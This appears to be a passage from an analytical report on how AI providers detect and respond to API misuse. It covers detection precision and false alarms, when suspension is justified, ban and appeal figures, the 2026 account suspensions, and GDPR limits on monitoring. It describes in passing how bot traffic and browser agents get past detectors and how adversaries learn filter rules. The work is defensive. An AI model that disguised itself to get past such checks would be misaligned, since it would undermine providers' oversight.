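Independent tests of similar products are less encouraging. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought website traffic from 20 sellers who advertised it as realistic or undetectable, and sent it to a site protected by two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD. DataDome missed about 45% of the 507,080 automated requests, and BotD missed about 53%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures.) The companies advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%, though those figures presumably cover easier traffic as well. Results also varied widely by seller. DataDome missed 3% of one seller's requests but 97% of another's.

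The disguises often contained contradictions. For example, a browser might report a particular phone model but a screen size that model doesn't have. Rules that checked for such contradictions cut the number of missed requests by almost half, but they also flagged about 3% of requests from real users.

AI agents that operate a web browser are a newer problem. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them from January to May 2026 on websites with various protections, including picture puzzles, computing tasks and free tools from the security company Cloudflare. Some agents got past all of them. *FP-Agent* (2026) also tested Cloudflare's free controls and found that they stopped one agent, probably because it identified itself, while six others completed their tasks.

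Fayolle and colleagues could nevertheless distinguish every agent from a human by combining details of its network connection, headers and browser. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to recognise. Imitating a human is therefore harder than it looks, because each detail is easy to change but all of them have to match. Detection is also easier because real people rarely behave like the perfectly informed opponents in the early models. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that they may put effort into changing a feature in the wrong direction.

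### Secret rules

Providers could make evasion harder by keeping their rules secret, but Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* showed how an outsider can efficiently learn enough about certain simple spam filters to get past them, without the perfect knowledge that Dalvi and colleagues had assumed. Hardt and colleagues accept, however, that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well.

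Secrecy is much more useful for some detection rules than for others. If a provider announced that it looks for a certain contradiction in browser details, users would probably remove the contradiction within days. There would be much less risk in announcing that it investigates anyone who collects millions of answers on one narrow subject, because a distiller can't easily do without the answers. A provider that relies mostly on features that are hard to change can therefore be more open about its rules.

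Developers also need enough information to challenge a mistake. A provider could tell the recipe assistant's developer that one end user sent 600 requests with code last Tuesday night. The developer could check this against its own records, and the message wouldn't reveal the threshold or what else the provider measured. A dishonest developer would also learn a little from the message. Repeated warnings would reveal more, especially if each one came immediately after the request that caused it. A provider can instead wait and act on several accounts together, but in the meantime honest developers whose keys were stolen would be paying for the thief's requests.

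Outsiders can also examine the rules in private. The six testers of Brown and colleagues' system saw its scores and groups, and the faults they found led to improvements. Independent auditors with similar access could check how often a provider's rules are wrong without making the rules public. That seems better than asking developers to trust rules that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Is raising the cost enough?

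Imperfect detection can still put a reseller out of business. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, too, the spammer stops when disguise costs more than it earns. But the same extra cost affects other kinds of misuse very differently. The table assumes that better checks add a tenth of a cent to the cost of each request. The request counts for the relay and the dangerous project are invented.

| Actor | Requests | Extra cost |
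|---|---|---|
| Relay selling half-cent answers at 10% of the official price | 100,000 a day | $100 a day, against income of $50 |
| AI company collecting training data | 13 million | $13,000 in total |
| Person who needs help with one dangerous project | 20 | 2 cents |

The extra cost would force the relay to close or find cheaper access. The AI company would hardly notice it, so limits on speed and the risk of losing its accounts would matter more. The person with the dangerous project wouldn't notice the cost even if it were a thousand times higher.

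Repeated attempts also favour someone who needs only one success. If a check stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. Attempts with similar wording would probably fail together, which makes the true figure lower, but a provider shouldn't count on a patient opponent using similar wording. For the most dangerous requests, the provider needs a model that refuses, a check on the answer before anyone receives it, and probably some control over who can use the relevant abilities.

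Where the actor goes next also matters. If a script's owner leaves the recipe assistant for an easier target, the recipe developer's problem is over, though someone else now pays the bill. But the public is in as much danger as before if a person planning serious harm moves to a provider with weaker checks.

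## What false alarms cost

A provider could catch more of these people by making its detectors more sensitive, but they would then flag more honest customers too.

### How many alarms are right

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the share of alarms that are right, which is the detector's precision:

P(misuse | alarm) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

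Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. A provider might have 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1 in 1,000 belongs to a misuser. A detector that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would raise 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
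|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 33% |

Catching every misuser would barely improve the precision. If a detector missed half of them but had the lower false positive rate, its flags would be correct about four times as often as the original detector's.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affected ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than one innocent record in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. He doubted that faster computers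 would help, since they produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

He also worried about the person answering the alarms. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a system that was wrong half the time. A reviewer who rejects 92 flags out of 100 would probably start rejecting them out of habit. At 20 accounts a day, one reviewer would also need about 545 working days to check the 10,890 flags in the first row, compared with 95 for the 1,899 flags in the third.

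A second check can help a great deal. If the provider ran another detector with the same error rates on the flagged accounts, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 810 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the share would be lower, because two detectors often flag the same unusual accounts by mistake. A second check that uses different evidence, such as payment records when the first check used topics, should come closer to 89%.

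A false positive rate also needs a time period. If a detector tested every account daily and had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each honest one, 97% of honest customers would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. The real share would be lower because the detector would repeatedly flag the same unusual accounts.

### When to suspend

An alarm with an 8% chance of being right may still deserve a response, since a missed case can cost far more than a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to choose whichever action has the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability of misuse, C the cost of a wrongful suspension, and L the loss that a justified suspension would prevent. Suspending has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and leaving the account alone has an expected cost of pL, so the provider should suspend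 only if

p > C / (C + L)

If a wrongful suspension costs $50,000 and a justified one prevents a loss of $10,000, the threshold for suspending is a misuse probability of 50,000 / 60,000, or about 83%. An alert from either of the detectors with a 90% detection rate, on its own, leaves the probability of misuse far below that.

Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate. In his example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraud and earns 2% if it approves a genuine payment. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraud is worth $20 because it may prevent others. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 34%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%.

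Losses from model misuse vary much more in size than card payments do. In the next table, C stays at $50,000 and all the losses are invented.

| Suspected misuse | Loss prevented | Suspend above |
|---|---|---|
| A script that uses a free chatbot for homework | $500 | 99% |
| A small invoice fraud | $10,000 | 83% |
| A break-in at a large company | $1 million | 5% |
| Work on a weapon that could kill many people | $1 billion | 0.005% |

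A single threshold can't work for all of these. At 83%, the provider would ignore an account with a 50% chance of being used for weapons work. At 0.005%, it would have to suspend every customer for freeloading, because the 0.1% base rate is already above the threshold.

The last row also leads to an uncomfortable result for weapons. If one account in a million is involved in such work, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 10,000 honest accounts for a 90% chance of catching the dangerous one. Suspending them all would cost $500 million and prevent an expected loss of $900 million, so it is justified under the rule. But this result depends entirely on a loss that nobody can estimate well, and the provider can usually prevent most of that loss at a lower cost by refusing the dangerous request and leaving the account open. A biology student who is wrongly refused loses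 some time, so C might be $10 instead of $50,000. For these requests, it makes sense to refuse on fairly weak suspicion but require much stronger evidence before closing an account.

Elkan's rule uses the loss a suspension prevents, which can be much smaller than the harm the customer is doing. If a relay usually returns under new accounts within three days, closing its old ones prevents about three days of loss. Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. A provider that counted a customer's fees both as a cost of suspending and as a benefit of not suspending would count them twice and set its threshold too high.

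### Suspending a wrapper

So far the calculation assumes that a justified suspension harms no innocent people. That is roughly true of a cover application with no real users. But if one person has been using the recipe assistant to write scam messages, closing the developer's account also cuts off everyone who uses it for recipes.

Let U be the harm to the developer and the innocent end users when the provider is right that somebody is misusing the application. The provider should then suspend only if

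p × (L − U) > (1 − p) × C

If U is larger than L, suspension isn't justified even when misuse is certain. With 5,000 users who each lose $3 worth of convenience, U is $15,000 before counting the developer's losses, so suspending the assistant to prevent a $10,000 fraud would do more harm than good. In Elkan's general treatment, a set of costs is reasonable only if a wrong label always costs more than the right one. When suspending a real misuser's account costs more than leaving it open, the costs fail this condition and the best policy is never to suspend.

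Popular wrappers are also the most likely to have an abusive user. If one end user in 10,000 is abusive, the chance of having at least one is 39% for an application with 5,000 users and 99% for one with 50,000. A provider that closed every account with a confirmed case of abuse would therefore close the accounts of nearly all its most successful customers. It needs to estimate the chance that the developer is responsible separately from the chance that someone is misusing the application. If the developer sends end-user identifiers, the provider can block only the abusive user.

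A cutoff in 2025 gives some idea of the effect on end users, although it had nothing to do with suspected fraud. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.x models. Windsurf immediately removed direct access for free users and asked people to use their own Anthropic keys. Paying users got direct access back some weeks later. Windsurf could still offer a rival model from Google, but an application that depended on one provider would have had to shut down.

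### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. For the previous six months, Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%.

Besides bans for harmful use, these totals include bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or for connecting from countries it doesn't serve. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase on the page. Relays that register accounts in bulk could explain much of it, and the owner of 5,000 such accounts is unlikely to appeal each ban.

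OpenAI appears not to publish a comparable worldwide total. Its *Trust & transparency* gives counts of government requests and child-safety reports for the same six months. OpenAI's EU figures for 2025, which are in separate data files, would be a poor substitute. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company records some warnings in the same category as suspensions, so a count from that category would include people who never lost access. The services listed include ChatGPT and the custom chatbots in OpenAI's store but not the developer API, so the figures leave out most of the wrappers discussed here.

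Anthropic's 42,000 reversals equal 0.4% of its 11.4 million bans, but this understates the share of bans that were mistakes because many wrongly banned people never appeal. They may open a new account, move to a competitor, or decide an appeal isn't worth the trouble. If half of them appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, 42,000 reversals would mean 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of the total. If only a tenth appealed, at the same success rate, there would be 525,000, or 4.6%. End users of a suspended wrapper don't appear in the appeals because they have no account with the provider, so one appeal from the recipe assistant's developer would represent 5,000 people.

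Some reversals happen without an appeal. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI reported in its status log, as copied in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), that a fault had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". OpenAI restored them the same day. A count of successful appeals would presumably miss these reversals.

One customer, Madbaron (2026), claimed in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that appealing had made things worse. He wrote that he appealed immediately and received an automatic refusal, while people who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's support staff told him they could not reopen a final decision. A staff member later replied that OpenAI had banned him a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed his case by hand. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and statistics on appeals would count his as refused either way.

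Reversing a ban doesn't prove that it was wrong, since a provider may forgive a customer who did break a rule. To measure its errors, a provider could have reviewers reassess a random sample of bans without knowing the original reasons. If they rejected 30 of 1,000 bans, the share of wrongful bans would probably be between 2% and 4%. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of all legitimate accounts that are banned.

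### The coding-tool suspensions of 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside coding tools that had been using its flat-rate subscriptions. Tools such as OpenCode sent headers that made their requests look as if they came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program. The subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, and one user estimated that a month of heavy use could cost more than $1,000 at the normal API price. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said Anthropic had meant to block the tools, but its abuse filters had also automatically banned some users' accounts by mistake. An Anthropic employee later confirmed that the company had lifted all known bans from this cause (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts were banned by mistake.

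Google had a similar dispute in February over Antigravity, its own coding product. Some customers, including people on a $250-a-month plan, had connected their Antigravity logins to an open-source agent called OpenClaw. According to VentureBeat, Varun Mohan of Google said this had badly slowed the service for other users and that Google had needed a quick way to stop it. He also acknowledged that some affected users had not known about the rule. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google blocked accounts where most of the activity, often more than 90%, came from outside Antigravity.

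Google said it had blocked customers only from Antigravity, but some reported losing their entire Google accounts, and one posted a screenshot of an email saying so. The email mentioned a policy violation but not OpenClaw, so something else may have caused that suspension.

On February 27, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. Google kept its rule against those tools but promised clear steps for getting an account back in future, according to the statement reproduced in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026). Google staff also announced a "system-wide automated unban" in a forum thread called *Account banned for using opencode, I didn't know*, started by a user who had followed a YouTube video.

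These cases involve different kinds of mistake. Anthropic said its automatic bans were errors. Google's detector seems to have mostly identified what people were doing correctly. An account with over 90% of its traffic from another program is easy to classify, and Google still considers this a violation. Google's mistake was cutting off paying customers, some of whom hadn't known the rule, without a warning email. One of them wrote in *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity* that a non-profit's conservation work had stopped as a result.

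OpenAI's closures around November 8 are harder to assess. Many users reported losing ChatGPT accounts without warning, including some on the $200-a-month plan, and 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) found that OpenAI had published neither the number of closures nor a specific explanation. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) collected reports from people who had resold free credit, shared subscriptions or run relays, and from others who said they had done none of these. According to 杨 (2026), in *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户*, some users who said they had kept the rules reported being banned because OpenAI's system had linked them to accounts it had already closed. False links between accounts would produce reports like these, but a reseller would also say he had kept the rules, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) rightly calls the user reports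 unverified.

### Responses short of suspension

*Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a customer's post on Google's forum, suggested rate limits instead of permanent bans when an agent's use spikes. Rate limits would have dealt with the overload Google complained about. Providers have several such options, and some also produce evidence.

| Response | Cost to an honest customer | What the provider may learn |
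|---|---|---|
| Ask what changed | A few minutes | Whether the explanation fits the traffic |
| Slow the answers | Some waiting | Whether requests keep coming at the new maximum speed all night, as a script's might |
| Limit daily volume | Some failed requests | Whether the missing requests turn up in other accounts |
| Send requests to a weaker model | Worse answers | Whether the user needed the stronger model |
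| Have a person review the account | None directly, though staff may read private text | Usually more than any automatic test |
| Suspend | Everything the account was for | Very little, unless the customer appeals |

Sending requests to a weaker model is a good test for misuse because most cooks wouldn't notice if the recipe assistant became slightly less capable, whereas a company collecting a strong model's answers for training would have no reason to continue. However, the developer is paying for the stronger model. A provider that secretly switched models would be acting much like a dishonest relay, and the developer might waste days looking for a fault in its own software.

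The decision rule also works for these milder responses, each with its own C and L. The table below uses invented figures for a script that would cause $10,000 of losses if the provider did nothing. The last three columns show the expected benefit of each response, p × L − (1 − p) × C, at three probabilities of misuse.

| Response | C | L | At 8% | At 47% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | $20 | $1,000 | $60 | $460 | $970 |
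| Slow | $200 | $5,000 | $230 | $2,260 | $4,840 |
| Limit | $500 | $8,000 | $200 | $3,530 | $7,750 |
| Suspend | $50,000 | $10,000 | −$45,000 | −$21,600 | $8,200 |

The first detector has a precision of 8%, and at that level the best response is to slow the account. At 47%, the best response is to limit the account. Suspension becomes better than doing nothing when precision reaches 83%, but it becomes better than a limit only at about 96%. A provider that compares suspension only with doing nothing will therefore suspend too many people.

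For a dangerous project that needs only a few requests, L for a limit would be close to zero. Refusal or human review would be better, and perhaps suspension while a person looks at the account. But even a short suspension can be expensive for a wrapper. If a shop's support chatbot is down from the Friday before Christmas until Monday, the shop loses customers it can't win back.

Any response works better if the provider gives a reason. In a forum post titled *Appeal*, one Antigravity customer wrote that Google had reinstated him after three days, then suspended him again even though he had stopped using OpenClaw with his Google login. He had concluded that the real cause was an extension that automatically sent messages to make his usage allowance reset early. If he is right, mentioning automatic messages in the first notice would have prevented the second suspension and the second appeal.

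### Who bears the mistakes

The provider chooses the threshold, but other people often bear much of the cost of a false alarm. A small developer that pays $200 a month is worth $2,400 a year to the provider. If the provider counts only that revenue as the cost of a false alarm, C, and the preventable loss from misuse is $10,000, it will suspend the account when the probability of misuse reaches about 19%. But a wrongly suspended developer may lose a $50,000 business, and using that loss as C instead would raise the threshold to 83%.

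Freeloading costs the provider or developer money directly, while invoice fraud costs the victim. A provider that considered only its own finances would therefore act too quickly against freeloaders and too slowly against a well-paying customer who cheats other people. Reputation, lawsuits and regulators all help counter this bias, but a small developer who is wrongly suspended usually has little influence on any of them.

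The provider's own costs also change. Fawcett and Provost noted that the cost of a false alarm at their phone company varied with the staffing of its fraud team, and that the cost of missed fraud depended on contracts with other carriers. They wanted a detector that could adjust its alarms when these costs changed. If a model provider used such a detector, honest customers could become more likely to lose access when reviewers are busy, which is hard to defend to them.

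False alarms aren't spread evenly among honest users either. Suppose that 1% of the 999,000 legitimate accounts in the first example have unusual habits and that the detector flags 30% of those. They would account for about 3,000 of the 9,990 false alarms. Everyone else would have a false positive rate of about 0.7%, and the overall rate would still be the 1% that the provider reports. These customers might include a penetration tester who asks about break-ins all day, a translator who works in nine languages, or a family that shares one payment card among several accounts. A provider that tested its detector only on typical customers would underestimate how often it flags these people.

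机器之心 describes a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" after he had been reverse engineering software (taking programs apart to see how they work). Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and told him it had never banned reverse engineering. He got the account back because his work was legal and a person presumably understood it, but he had gone a long time without a tool he used for work.

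Providers can reduce the damage at little expense. Anthropic lets people whose individual accounts were banned under its usage policy log in to export their data, whereas some of the OpenAI users in November complained that they had lost years of chats and working material. A provider could also refund the fees for a wrongful suspension, or pay part of the cost of lost business, which would give it a reason to use a more realistic C. When a reviewer has cleared someone's unusual work, a note on the account could prevent another suspension for the same thing, although it would also help anyone who stole the account.

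## Privacy limits on monitoring

Much of the evidence that could prevent a wrongful suspension or expose a cover application is private. For example, someone presumably had to look at the security researcher's requests before OpenAI could tell him that it had never banned reverse engineering. A provider therefore has to decide how closely to examine its customers' traffic, which includes messages from people who may not know the provider exists.

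### From billing totals to human reading

The mildest form of monitoring uses numbers that the provider needs for its bills anyway, and the most intrusive is a person reading conversations.

| What the provider examines | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Billing totals | A script or thief that adds a lot of traffic | Small-scale misuse; a change in what people ask about |
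| Request metadata, such as times, lengths and network addresses | Accounts under common control; a program that runs all night | A fraudulent letter of ordinary length, sent at an ordinary hour |
| Automated labels on text | Harmful requests; off-purpose use | Misuse that has no label yet; tasks split into innocent parts |
| Stored text, searched by programs | Split tasks; earlier uses of a newly discovered method | Harm that depends on facts outside the text |
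| Text read by a person | Cover applications and disputed cases | Most traffic, because nobody could read it all |

The order is only approximate. Suppose someone opens a support app for people with HIV at 3 a.m. every night. The provider knows which developer's account the requests come from, and a stable end-user identifier would show that the same person keeps returning. That reveals more about her than a label marking one of her messages as containing code. Metadata can also point to particular organisations, and Anthropic has used it to attribute distillation campaigns to rival companies.

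Microsoft lets employees read flagged text only when automated checks are inconclusive. A model re-examines flagged prompts first, without the monitoring system storing them. Employees who then need to read the text must get a manager's approval and use a specially secured computer. For services in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review, but Microsoft warns that this may make its detection less accurate.

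### A company the end user has never heard of

A cook who uses the recipe assistant sees the developer's name, but the app doesn't have to name the company that runs the model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires the developer to tell her who receives her data, though a privacy notice can give a category such as "AI service providers". Under a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, she can usually get the actual names by formally requesting her data, but few cooks will do this.

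Large companies often have stricter duties to their own customers. Those that Anthropic consulted said that trusting another company with data meant notifying all their customers and changing contracts, which was one reason they wanted to keep the logs in their own cloud storage.

The cook may be happy for a recipe company to remember her allergies, but she may not have considered that a second company might scan them for signs of misuse. If a false alarm led a reviewer to read her conversation, she would probably never find out. People mentioned in other users' prompts, such as a man whose sister asks a chatbot how to help with his depression, know even less and haven't agreed to anything.

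### Monitoring under the GDPR

The GDPR distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a *processor*, which handles data on a controller's instructions. Javadi and colleagues argued in 2020 that monitoring could put AI providers in a difficult legal position:

1. Network addresses, prompts and answers often contain personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Totals for a whole account usually don't.
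2. A provider that monitors for misuse decides why and how to do it, so it is probably a controller for that monitoring.
3. Some of the data will concern health, religion or another category that the GDPR specially protects. The provider can't tell which data this applies to without processing it, so it may have to treat large amounts as sensitive.
4. Processing sensitive data would probably require explicit consent, but the provider can't ask people for consent without first processing the data to find out who they are.
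5. If monitoring reveals something illegal, the provider may have to act or face liability, so it might prefer to "play dumb".

Prompts can contain personal data even when the user's identifier is hashed, because people include names, addresses and medical histories in them. The hashed identifier itself might not be personal data for a provider that has no reasonable way to find out whose it is. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. But the court also held that the organisation collecting the data must tell people who their data will go to, even if the recipient can't identify them. The developer of a recipe app therefore can't use hashing as a reason to leave the model provider out of its privacy notice.

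Providers tend to describe themselves as processors, as Anthropic does for its API in *API and data retention*, but the GDPR treats a processor that sets its own purposes for processing data as a controller for that processing. If a developer asks the provider to look for stolen keys, the provider can reasonably say it is following instructions. That claim is much harder to defend when the provider searches for evidence against the developer and then closes the developer's account.

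Consent is less of an obstacle than the argument suggests, because a company can process ordinary personal data without it on the basis of *legitimate interests*. The processing must be necessary, and people's own interests must not outweigh the company's. The GDPR's introductory text lists preventing fraud as one such interest. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models that gave better threat detection as another possible example. The opinion also made people's reasonable expectations part of the test, which is a problem for a provider whose end users have never heard of it.

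Sensitive data remains a problem. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rules. This supports Javadi and colleagues' cautious approach. The developer can reach users even if the provider can't, so it could ask them for explicit consent on the provider's behalf when they sign up. But consent has to be voluntary, so a fraudster could refuse to be monitored. Asking at sign-up would also miss people who never sign up, such as the man with depression.

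Javadi and colleagues suggested that a law requiring monitoring could solve this, because the GDPR permits the use of sensitive data for a substantial public interest if a law provides suitable safeguards. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of the most capable general models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the code of practice published in July 2025 calls for monitoring after release. But these general duties don't make clear whether a provider must scan every customer's messages, or how it should protect the people whose illnesses are mentioned in them. A provider that treated these duties as permission to scan everything would take a considerable legal risk.

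### Does it help not to know?

The liability part of the argument is more dated, because Javadi and colleagues wrote when the E-Commerce Directive governed online intermediaries in the EU. Under the directive, a company that stored customers' information wasn't liable for illegal material if it played a passive role and didn't know about the material. They worried that monitoring could make the provider's role active and make it aware of illegal material.

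In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that using technology to detect infringing videos did not by itself give YouTube the kind of active role that would remove its protection from liability. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, says that companies do not lose this protection merely because they investigate illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. It also rules out any general obligation to monitor. Looking for misuse is therefore safer than it seemed in 2020, but ignoring specific evidence is not, since a provider that confirms an invoice fraud and leaves the account open can't claim ignorance.

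It is also unclear whether this protection covers model providers. The protection for hosting applies to information that a customer supplies and the company stores, but the provider's own model writes the answers, and under some contracts the provider stores nothing. Javadi and colleagues had similar doubts about the AI services of their day. OpenAI's reports under the Digital Services Act leave out its developer API, so the status of most wrappers is still unclear.

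Without the special protection for hosting, a provider's liability would depend largely on national law, and deliberately avoiding evidence of fraud might not help its defence. The protection also does not remove privacy duties. In December 2025, the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could not use it to avoid its obligations under the GDPR.

### What providers keep

Most providers' terms distinguish between ordinary customers and those with a zero-retention contract, but neither "30 days" nor "zero" is a complete description.

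| Arrangement | Prompts and answers | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default for the API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer where the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | Not kept after the request | Safety signals; images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic, most models | Not kept by default | Flagged inputs and outputs, for up to two years |
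| Anthropic, most capable models | 30 days | Flagged inputs and outputs, for up to two years |
| Anthropic, older zero-retention contracts | Not kept after the answer | Classifier results; flagged inputs and outputs, for up to two years |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own storage, if it chooses this | Alerts, which go to the customer |

Anthropic's developer documentation says the company does not keep conversation content by default, but its *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. A customer with strict requirements should therefore rely on its contract. If Amazon or Google runs the Claude model, that company is the data processor and its terms apply. The 30-day rule for Anthropic's most capable models still applies, with the logs kept in the cloud company's environment.

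Because of the exceptions, a false alarm can also affect someone's privacy. Suppose Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the recipe assistant's requests, and the company kept each of them for two years. If that came to two requests a day, the company would eventually hold about 1,460 innocent requests, even under a zero-retention contract. They would be a small share of the traffic, but would probably include a disproportionate number of messages about illness, violence or other sensitive subjects.

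#### The dispute over 30 days

Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention requirement in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes a statement in which the company promised to log every time staff accessed the data and to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". Anthropic also said the retained data would help it reduce false positives.

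Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), acknowledged that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors didn't follow, and OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention. Two weeks later, Anthropic introduced its own alternative and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable models until the alternative was ready.

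Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models because of the retention requirement. She also writes that regulated companies couldn't adopt them because storing the data would violate the GDPR. That claim is too broad. The GDPR requires a good reason for keeping personal data and a limit on how long it is kept, but it doesn't ban 30-day logs outright. Banks and law firms may have stricter duties of their own.

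Both companies agreed that some attacks show up only across several conversations. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave Axios the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he described Anthropic and OpenAI as disagreeing about where to keep the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He added that OpenAI's approach shifts the investigation to the customer. A large bank can probably handle that, but a two-person recipe company may have nobody who can.

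Under Anthropic's new arrangement, customers who choose their own storage pay their cloud company for it, and some features stop working, including submitting large batches of requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans.

#### Profiles without history

A provider can build usage profiles under zero retention by keeping daily counts without storing any text. Under its older zero-retention contracts, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which would be enough to profile harmful requests but not topics.

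Providers could also keep hashes to detect changes to a system prompt, even under zero retention. Anthropic already allows a feature under zero retention that briefly stores hashes and length estimates from one request to compare them with the next.

A provider that doesn't store request text can't re-examine past requests. If it discovers a relay and learns what the relay's requests look like, 30 days of stored text would let it search for earlier requests and find the relay's other accounts. If it kept only classifier labels, it can't find those accounts until the relay uses them again, unless the labels happened to record the right feature. It also can't relabel old requests after fixing a mistake in the classifier. If it suspended someone because of that mistake, the customer may have the only copy of the evidence.

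Even a provider that keeps data for 30 days will have deleted the first part of an attack if the second comes 40 days later. Daily counts could cover a longer period, but a zero-retention contract may not permit them, depending on its wording. Willing sensibly advises customers to ask whether "zero" covers logs, metadata, telemetry (automatic reports on how software is running) and safety signals.

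### Patterns without names

Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early attempt to learn from conversations without having staff read them. A language model noted each conversation's topic and other features. The system grouped similar conversations, and a model that was told to leave out private details wrote a title and summary for each group. The system then dropped groups that came from too few accounts, and another model checked what remained for personal information.

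Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing text to push websites up search rankings. No individual prompt obviously broke a rule, but the prompts' similar structure stood out when Clio grouped them. Anthropic had to identify the accounts before it could close them, so it ran Clio separately for safety work, in a form that let a small number of authorised staff link the results to accounts.

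Aggregate methods can reveal misuse without identifying who is responsible. A summary might show that 40 accounts are requesting imitation bank login pages, but a provider that has deleted the account numbers can only improve its model's refusals and wait. It could instead encrypt the account numbers and require two people's approval to unlock each one. This would be a reasonable compromise, but privacy would then depend on staff following the rules, since those who can unlock a fraudster's account number can also unlock an innocent user's. Summaries that require a minimum group size may also miss a person working alone on something dangerous.

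#### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* replaces Clio's instructions and thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. A method M satisfies it if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set of results R,

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 1, including the cook's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would have been without it. In 2025, researchers at Google described Urania, a system that produces summaries like Clio's with this kind of guarantee. Its language model writes each summary from privately selected keywords and doesn't see the conversations in the group.

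For a simple count, the usual method is to add random noise with a standard deviation of √2 × c / ε, where c is the most one person can add to the count. Suppose the provider counts how many of the recipe assistant's users requested code today. Each person adds at most one, so for ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If 500 cooks try a new feature, the increase in the count will be obvious despite the noise.

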